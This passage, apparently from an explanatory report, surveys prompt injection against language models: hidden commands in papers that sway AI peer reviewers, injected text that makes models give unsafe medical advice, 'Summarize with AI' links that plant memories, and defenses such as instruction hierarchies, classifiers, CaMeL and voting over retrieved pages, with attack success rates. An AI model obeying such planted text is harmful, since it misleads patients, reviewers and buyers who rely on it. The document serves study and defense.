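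In those cases the hidden text clearly changed what a reviewer submitted. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI but submitted reviews without the phrases. The organizers' request was also harmless, and a model may be more likely to follow it than a request to praise a bad paper. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

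Another conference, NeurIPS, did the same in 2026. Hidden instructions can also hurt innocent authors. One reviewer, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

### How much hidden text changes review scores

Experiments that hid requests for praise in papers reviewed by LLMs have produced very different results. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden request raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with hidden requests, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any hidden text.

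Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, dealt with this ceiling by looking at papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They used a doctored font, so that a person saw an ordinary notice while software extracted a command. The table shows the share of low-scoring papers that then received at least 8, for five of the 12 models and all three sets of conference papers:

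| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.4% |

The developer seems to matter more than the model's age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, did far worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The researchers did not score the papers a second time without the hidden text, so some of the small increases in the last two rows may be ordinary variation.

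In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots review 180 medical manuscripts in the summer of 2025, then hid an instruction in the manuscripts opposing each chatbot's first verdict. The chatbots changed their verdict 84.4% of the time. They still changed it 76.8% of the time when the prompt told them to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, and the researchers concluded that warnings barely help.

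That conclusion is too strong for the case that authors care about. The chatbots had accepted most manuscripts at first, so nearly 90% of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which no author would want. Separating the two kinds gives a different picture:

| Hidden instruction | Verdicts changed, no warning | Verdicts changed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend rejection | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |
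| Recommend acceptance | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

The warning nearly halved the success rate of requests for acceptance, though this result rests on only 77 cases and the study had no repeat reviews without hidden text. A model could also flag the instruction and still follow it. After the warning, DeepSeek's model pointed out the hidden text in 61% of the 180 manuscripts but changed its verdict in 179 of them.

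Hidden text can also make AI reviewers miss flaws, which makes their reviews less useful even to an editor who ignores the scores. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) added flaws to versions of one urology paper. The share of reviews that identified every flaw in the methods section fell from 56.3% to 25.6% when the paper contained hidden praise. The study tested three small models that are now old.

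Rewording a paper may raise a model's rating even when the model resists hidden commands. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini did not raise any low-scoring paper to 8. But *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording abstracts alone raised the same model's ratings by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. It left the science unchanged and added no hidden commands for a search to find.

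### Injected text in medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 12 scenarios tested unsafe recommendations, including red ginseng for rectal bleeding, an opioid for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with injected text (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without it. Two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 69.4% of the injected conversations.

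The 94.4% figure is a poor guide to what a planted web page could do. The researchers added their text to the patient's own message. To do the same, an attacker would have to control software between the patient and the model, such as a malicious browser extension. Publishing a web page is much easier, but the invented-warning experiments suggest that models give search results less weight than the user's words.

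In five of the study's 12 scenarios, the injected text combined commands with made-up guidelines or meta-analyses. A model might therefore have recommended thalidomide because it believed a fake study, not because it obeyed an order. Larger models did no better on thalidomide. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. With so few runs, even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

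*MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, comes closer to the four-drug question because some of its commands are in retrieved documents, such as a fake guideline update. Across 13 models, a larger share of failures were moderate in severity when the command came from a document than when it came from the user's message. Moderate failures may be harder to catch, though, since a doctor would probably notice thalidomide in pregnancy sooner than a slightly wrong choice of blood-pressure drug.

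### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. The button is a link that opens the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the article and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some messages tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Companies don't need much skill to do this, because free software creates the buttons. Its makers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

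The command arrives as a message the user appears to have typed, so a model that correctly ignores every command in retrieved web pages could still obey it.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many readers clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or whether any later answer changed. It said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Microsoft sells security software that can find these links, so its view that the practice is "already widespread" calls for some caution. But it looked only at links in email, so it probably missed many companies that put the buttons on their websites.

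### Why memory matters

A planted page has to reach the model's context again for each new question, but a planted memory may need to be stored only once. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a simulated assistant that could save notes. An injected command made the assistant save part of that command in its notes. The researchers then reset the assistant. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, and then it began following the command again.

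Later studies tested commercial models and more realistic memory systems. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store a false memory about the user. The memory could stay unused until a relevant question came up, long after the original document had left the context. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction that an agent stored in its first session was still in its input before its twentieth session, because the software always includes that part of memory. In another system, a memory search returned a harmless fact, and the software then added a linked record containing the planted text.

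Suppose 1,000 doctors click a link from the maker of drug C, and the assistant stores the memory for 10% of them. Each doctor asks 40 questions about blood-pressure drugs over the next year, and the memory raises the chance of a recommendation for drug C by five percentage points. (All of these figures are made up.) The number of extra recommendations is

1,000 × 0.10 × 40 × 0.05 = 200

If the same text reached all 1,000 doctors' assistants but affected only one answer from each, it would add 50, a quarter of what it adds when stored for a tenth of the doctors.

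A memory is also harder to trace than a page. An answer that relies on a planted page often cites it, but a planted preference looks like the doctor's own. Even if the company deleted its article, the memory would remain. Users can usually view and delete what an assistant has stored, but they would first have to suspect that a memory was planted.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that store and retrieve memories freely do better on long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Developers therefore can't remove the risk simply by making memory work better. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes attacks in which stored text keeps promoting an item in later recommendations, and others in which one agent persuades another to store a planted goal.

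### When an agent can buy or send

Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance chief who asks an AI assistant to compare cloud computing vendors. Weeks earlier, the executive had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button carrying an instruction for the assistant to remember one vendor as the best. The assistant now strongly recommends that vendor, and the company signs a multiyear contract worth millions of dollars.

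In this story a person still reads the analysis and makes the decision. Suppose the executive instead asks an agent to collect quotes, choose a vendor and place the order. The memory could affect which vendors the agent contacts, how it compares their offers and which one it pays. The agent might ask for approval before paying, but the approval screen would probably show the vendor and the price, not the memory that influenced the choice.

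Microsoft did not test this purchase. Davidson and colleagues steered agents with invented warnings, but those agents only ranked products and did not buy any. *Hidden in Memory* did find that false memories can affect how agents use tools. Greshake and colleagues showed that an injected command can spread when an agent can send messages. In a simulation that sent no real email, their assistant read a message containing a command, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the command to them. The command could then take over the recipients' assistants.

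People would soon notice a flood of strange emails, but they might not notice a biased purchase. A spending limit would cap the loss from a fraudulent order, but it would not stop an agent from repeatedly choosing the same vendor when several offer reasonable prices.

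## Defenses that separate documents from commands

Developers can train a model to disregard commands in documents, screen text before the model acts on it, or restrict what the agent can do after reading it. Restricting the agent gives the strongest protection because it can work even when the model tries to follow such a command.

### Ranking instructions by source

An *instruction hierarchy* gives each source of text a level of authority. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt injection as a tool's output overriding the user's instructions.

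*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that developers create this ranking through training. In a training example, a user might ask for a summary of a page about drug C that contains a line telling AI systems to recommend the drug. Training then favors answers that summarize the page and ignore the line. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2024, using GPT-3.5, three levels of authority and artificial examples of conflicting instructions.

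Ranking instructions by priority only helps when they conflict, so promotional instructions can still influence the model. If a doctor asks which drug is best and a page tells the model to mention drug C, the two instructions don't clearly conflict. Some developers therefore train models to ignore all instructions in retrieved text. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists this among several methods.

The model also has to recognize the source correctly. In one example from *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for leading models, someone labels their own text a system instruction with priority 1,000 and asks for a secret PIN. A well-trained model should ignore that label and go by the tags the software added. Ye and colleagues found that models identify sources largely by how the text sounds, which suggests that learning to rely on the tags is hard.

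Most instruction hierarchies have few levels, so a hospital's own guideline and a stranger's blog may both count as tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared five-level training with three-level training and found a trade-off, with neither clearly better. It also tested embeddings that mark each piece of text with its source, an idea similar to *ASIDE*. The embeddings mostly changed how readily the model refused requests and did less to help it resolve conflicts between instructions correctly.

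Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted command but can't guarantee that it won't. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-ranked instructions. Some tests may also miss failures that occur in real use. IHEval, for example, gives the model prewritten tool calls and results, whereas a working agent chooses its own tools and has to deal with the consequences.

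### Screening text and actions

A classifier can check a document for injected commands before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes such classifiers, which the company calls probes. Another classifier examines the actions the agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic combines the two in a setting called auto mode.

In a test of agents using a web browser, attackers had ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Without these safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with none when auto mode was on. In a similar test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

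Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. That is true of a command to email out private files, which might look suspicious both in the document and as an action. It is less true of a command to choose a certain supplier, because the second classifier has little to detect in an order that looks like any other.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. As a hypothetical example, suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an injected command, and a classifier catches 95% of those pages but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Among a million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. If the system discarded every flagged page, about 98% of the discarded pages would be harmless. An article that warns doctors about hidden instructions and includes examples would likely be among them.

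### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, limits the damage a planted command can do if it fools a model. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models, so that the one that can direct tools never reads untrusted text. The other model reads that text and has no tools.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to find the delivery date in a wholesaler's latest email and send it to the head nurse. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, gives a clear account of how the system would handle such a request:

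1. The planning model receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the email, extract the date, look up the nurse's address, send the date there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the email's text.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns a date.
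4. The interpreter stores the date with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the proposed action, its details and their tags to a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the action.

If the email contains a command to forward the clinic's patient list, the command may mislead the reading model, but that model can't send anything. The worst it can do is return a wrong value where the program expects a date.

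The tags matter because a wrong value can still do damage. Suppose the manager had instead asked the agent to send a patient's file to the address in the email. A planted command could make the reading model return an attacker's address, and the program would still run as planned. Willison's division of labor alone would not prevent this. With CaMeL, the address would carry a tag showing that it came from an outside email, and a policy could forbid sending patient files to such addresses.

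Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants commands in the material they read. CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defenses: marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after that text, and giving the agent only the tools it needs.

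Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Debenedetti and colleagues report that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defense, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that an undefended agent could do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which seems likely, but some of it comes from the design, because a planner that can't read documents can't change its plan in response to what they contain. In OpenAI's example of research on cancer drugs, ChatGPT's second search named a drug that the user had never mentioned. With CaMeL, the planner would have to anticipate that step and write "search for any drug names found" into the program.

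The guarantee also depends on policies that somebody has to write, which can be loose enough to allow harmful actions or strict enough to block useful work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python is hard to check before it runs, and proposes a simpler language built for security. It also recommends using CaMeL alongside existing defenses such as sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach on a computer. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one that leaks private data, but CaMeL can check each message's contents and destination.

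CaMeL offers much less protection when the output is only advice, because there is no dangerous action to block. If a doctor asks which of four drugs is best, a command in a web page could make the reading model return "drug C", and the interpreter would pass that on as the answer.

### Current success rates

Most agents in use rely on trained models and classifiers, and developers now publish how often injected commands get past them. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the following rates between August and October 2026.

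Anthropic reports results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and used them in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make an agent leak data, destroy it, take over a system or send money. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
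|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts, when it operated a computer through the screen. Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's injection probes.

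OpenAI gives separate rates for direct attacks, which the user types, and indirect ones, such as a page planted for an agent to find. The indirect rate is the relevant one here. In August, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 0.05% of individual attempts and indirect ones in 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If OpenAI counted in the same way, roughly 2.9% of indirect attempts succeeded.

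It would be a mistake to compare OpenAI's 2.9% with Anthropic's 0.1%, because the companies used different attacks, tasks and safeguards.

### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a Gray Swan program attacked Fable 5.1 200 times in each of 40 scenarios. With the probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. The formula gives

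1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.016 ≈ 0.98

so the attacker should have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It actually broke into 18, or 45%.

The formula fails here because the scenarios were not equally hard. A rate of 2.05% over 8,000 attempts means about 164 successes, all of them in those 18 scenarios, where roughly one attempt in 22 worked. In the other 22 scenarios, 200 attempts produced nothing. Averaging easy and hard scenarios hides this difference, and the error grows with the number of attempts:

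| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer through the screen | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |

(The last row has no safeguards and comes from Anthropic's February 2026 figures, as VentureBeat reported them. With safeguards, the observed figure was 57.1%.)

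The formula could also underestimate the true figure. It treats attempts as independent, with the hundredth no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from each failure should improve.

An attacker who doesn't care which agent obeys can get around hard targets by trying many agents. Anthropic gives the example of one email with a hidden command sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate is 2%, the attacker can expect 20 successes. Similar agents might all obey or all refuse, which would make the result less predictable without changing the expected number.

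### Attackers who adapt

All these rates depend on who is attacking. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its attacking program, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking on:

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
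|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A stronger attack program raised the success rate against Opus 5 without probes from under 3% to over 90%. With probes on, the program still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

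The probes blocked about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the probes mostly missed the same attacks that Sonnet 5 failed to resist. If so, multiplying the two defenses' failure rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

A separate classifier also complicates Fable 5.1's results. Anthropic uses it to keep the model from helping with dangerous hacking, and it hands suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and every successful attack worked on that model, so a safeguard against misuse had made injection easier. Fable 5.1 resisted all 369 attacks that it handled itself, but those may have been easier to resist, since they had not looked enough like hacking to trigger the classifier.

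Anthropic considers the stronger test a stress test because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught. However, they can often open an account with the same product and practice there first.

An attack success rate from a fixed set of old attacks is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The browser test in which auto mode stopped every attack used attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so it is good evidence that auto mode stops those attacks but weaker evidence about attacks designed to get past auto mode. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had a similar limitation. According to VentureBeat, it covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

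CaMeL's protection depends less on the attacker's skill. A cleverer command might fool the reading model more often, but that model would still have no tools and the interpreter would still apply the same policy.

### A false price with no command

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to buy 500 boxes of gloves from the cheaper of two approved suppliers. Supplier A charges $10 a box and supplier B charges $12. The agent consults a price-comparison website that B secretly pays for. The site lists B's price correctly but gives A's as $13.

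The page contains no command for the model to disobey or a classifier to flag. With CaMeL, the planning model writes a sensible program that gets both prices, chooses the lower one and places the order. The reading model correctly extracts $13 and $12, and the interpreter correctly records that both came from the comparison site. The policy allows orders of up to $7,000 from either supplier, so the agent can order from B for $6,000. The invoice matches the quoted price, but the clinic has paid $1,000 too much.

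The clinic could require each price to come from the supplier's own website, and CaMeL's tags would let the interpreter enforce that policy. That would fix this order. But if B then advertised gloves at $9 on its own site and added a $4 handling charge to the invoice, the agent would choose B again. The policy would allow the false price because its tag would correctly identify B's site as the source.

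## Defenses that filter or outvote bad documents

The clinic overpaid for gloves because its agent relied on a false price. Preventing that requires a defense that deals with the content of documents. A filter removes suspect documents before the model reads them. Voting keeps them but compares the answers that different documents support, so one bad page can't determine the final answer alone.

### Blocking whole websites

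The crudest filter excludes every site where ordinary users can post. Zhang and colleagues had altered Reddit snippets to promote invented products. To test the filter, they blocked eight sites with user posts, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran their 176 questions on Co-STORM. Blocking the sites stops the attack because the altered page can no longer reach the agent.

Blocking pages lowered the measured quality of Co-STORM's reports only slightly. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The average score a grading model gave the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

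Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking degrades the reports, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. They argue that the measures barely reflect the mix of sources, since the grade mostly depends on how well the model writes and the diversity score largely misses what is distinctive about first-person accounts. This concern is fair, because someone trying to cancel Xfinity may learn more from a customer who managed it last week than from the company's help page, and a report without that customer's advice could still read well. A better test would check whether the advice worked.

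A blocklist also covers only the sites on it. The vendor that the Fudan team paid $14 used Sohu and Toutiao, which are not among the eight listed sites. The list also would not stop a company's own website or a ghostwritten journal article.

### Looking for odd text

Some filters examine the wording instead of the source. Many use *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

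perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity can catch attacks that use a computer search to find effective strings of tokens, because these strings often look like gibberish.

Promotional text written by a language model is hard to distinguish from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length, and the planted ones had lower perplexity on average. The three detectors they tested had AUROC scores of 0.675, 0.650 and 0.615. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

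Even these scores depend on treating fluent text as suspicious. The usual filter discards surprising text, so it would mostly throw out real people's posts and do worse than chance. Reversing the filter to discard fluent text would penalize anyone who writes clearly.

Developers could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted snippets it would catch.

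Checking the finished report did not help either. For Co-STORM, reports that mentioned the invented product had an average similarity of 0.86 to clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72. This comparison favors the attack because answers to different questions naturally differ more, so comparing two clean runs of the same question would have been fairer. Still, one added recommendation changes little in a long report, and an operator would not normally have a clean copy to compare.

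### A filter trained on optimized pages

Filters have even less to detect when a publisher rewrites a page to win citations without changing its facts. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, which defends against such generative engine optimization at two stages.

The first stage changes the ranking. The researchers trained a small reranking model on sets of three pages: an honest page, a rewritten version of it, and another honest page on the same question. The reranker learned to place both honest pages above the rewritten one. A penalty discouraged it from favoring one honest page over the other more than it had before training.

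The second stage gives the answering model a list of written rules about which sources to use, use only as a fallback, or leave out. Another model drafted the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that relied on it or discarded honest pages. Some rules keep the answering model from discarding honest pages just because they look polished. The answering model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models.

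Li, Shao and colleagues built the defense from only 36 examples and tested it on 616. Each test gave the system ten pages, one of them rewritten by one of seven GEO methods, and the reranker passed five to the answering model. These are averages over five models:

| | Answers citing the rewritten page | Honest pages cited, compared with a search containing no rewritten page |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.3% | 87.8% |
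| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The perplexity filter flagged a larger share of the honest pages (252 of 5,544, or 4.5%) than of the rewritten ones (15 of 616, or 2.4%).

GEO Defender's 94.1% is an average, and results varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 raised it by citing a larger number of honest pages with the defense than in a clean search. GPT-5.5 cited 86.7% as many as in a clean search, slightly fewer than it cited with no defense. Acting as judge, GPT-5.5 rated about a quarter of the defended answers worse than answers from clean searches and a quarter better.

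The 50.3% also overstates what rewriting achieved, because some of those pages would have earned a citation anyway. A page picked at random from the ten has a 50% chance of being among the five that reach the model, and the rewritten pages got there 56% of the time under ordinary ranking. GEO Defender cuts citations to 6.2%, which probably leaves a rewritten page worse off than if its owner had never changed it.

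That is a problem for honest publishers, who use the same methods. Li, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ only in intent, but they count every rewritten page in their test as an attack. A hospital that adds statistics and citations to its page on blood-pressure drugs could lose its place along with the maker of drug C. The test has no category for such a page, so the false-positive rate that matters most to publishers is unknown.

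The seven GEO methods were designed to win citations, not to get past GEO Defender. The defense worked well even against the four methods that weren't used to build it, which is encouraging. But a publisher who could test rewrites against it might get past it more often.

### Answering from one page at a time

Voting does not require anyone to recognize a bad page. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the approach for retrieval systems with a design called RobustRAG. With ten retrieved pages, it works as follows:

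1. The software gives the model the question and a single page, and repeats this for each page. The model produces ten separate answers, or "I don't know" where a page doesn't help.
2. If the question is multiple choice, the software counts the answers and picks the most common one.
3. If the answers are free text, it extracts keywords from each and counts each keyword once per answer. This lets it match "Mount Everest" with "Everest is the highest".
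4. It discards rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest, with none of the pages in its context.

A page that repeats "drug C" forty times therefore adds only one to the count. Under the researchers' settings for short questions, when there are ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them to be kept, so one page can't introduce a new name by itself. The separation also limits the damage from hidden instructions, because a command in one page can corrupt only the answer generated from that page.

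For a simple vote, the guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Suppose at most b of the retrieved pages are bad. Among the answers from the honest pages, let the leading answer have v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. The most damaging thing an attacker can do is give all b votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ > v₂ + b, or equivalently v₁ − v₂ > b

Suppose the maker of drug C seeded two of the ten pages in the four-drug question. If the eight honest pages give five votes to A, two to C and one to B, A leads C by three votes. The two seeded pages can't close that gap, so A wins five to four. If the maker seeds three pages and the seven honest ones give four votes to A, two to C and one to B, C wins five to four. Even if every honest page supports A, the vote can withstand at most four bad pages out of ten.

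If a vote has a wide enough margin, the wording of the bad pages doesn't matter, and even the stronger attack program that Gray Swan trained could not overturn the result.

The guarantee covers only questions where the margin is wide enough, so Xiang and colleagues report the share of questions guaranteed a right answer whatever the attacker writes. They tested 100 questions about recent news on a small model, Mistral-7B, and allowed one bad page in ten. On multiple-choice questions, the system answered 81% correctly with no attack and could guarantee correct answers to 71%. With free-text answers and keywords, the figures were 71% and 38%.

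The 38% is a minimum, and RobustRAG did better when the researchers ran an actual attack with planted falsehoods. It answered 72% of the free-text questions correctly, compared with 16% for an ordinary system, but took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system.

### Giving some sources more weight

Reducing pages to keywords loses detail, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) still has the model answer from one page at a time, but uses those answers to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. The main model reads the chosen pages in full.

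The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten pages, one of which contained an injected instruction. News questions are scored by percentage correct and biographies by a grading model, out of 100.

| | News: no attack | News: bad page ranked first | News: bad page ranked last | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: bad page ranked first | Biographies: bad page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
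| No defense | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, even on biographies, where RobustRAG lost about 20 points. Its mathematical guarantee is narrower in one respect, since it covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the pages and depends on the contradiction checker rarely making mistakes.

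The method uses search rank as a sign of reliability, so it protects best against pages that rank poorly. In a version that samples from 50 pages, a bad page got into the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last and 61.4% when it ranked first. The maker of drug C has an established website and a marketing budget, so its pages are more likely to rank near the top.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade their own checker with pages that made the model answer "A or B" when the right answer was A. The checker rarely treats this as a contradiction, and a bad page in first place now got past it for 72.4% of questions. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually settled on A. But a company promoting C may be content with "A or C". The invented restaurant Sol Azteca, for example, was listed with real restaurants and contradicted none of them.

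Another approach estimates each source's reliability from its record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, start with equal weights and let the sources vote on a set of test questions. They score each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, recalculate the weights and repeat. The final answer is the one given by the sources with the largest total weight.

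In one of their examples, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A plain vote picks 2018. The two sources behind it had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which add up to 0.58, while the source for 2017 had 0.89. The weighted vote therefore picks 2017, which is correct. (The method also rescales the weights, which widens the gap.)

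Cross-checking can go wrong from the start, though, if most sources repeat the same false answers to the test questions, because they win the first vote and the procedure rates them as reliable. Hwang and colleagues warn that specialized topics offer few references to check against, and that a trusted source can suddenly turn bad, for instance after someone hacks an account. A subtler problem is that a drug manufacturer could earn a high weight for its website by being accurate about doses, side effects and chemistry, then use that weight to sway the answer to the one question where it has a stake.

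Setting the weights by hand doesn't solve this. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns each type of source a reliability in advance. Its test had only ten questions and labeled the adversarial documents as low-reliability types. The paper acknowledges that a harder test would include documents whose type is unknown or misrepresented. Wyeth's ghostwritten reviews, for example, would have counted as peer-reviewed articles.

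Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid repeated calls to the language model by comparing embeddings of combinations of pages. They look for the combination closest to most of the others. This works only if more than half of all combinations are free of bad pages:

C(K − b, n) > ½ C(K, n)

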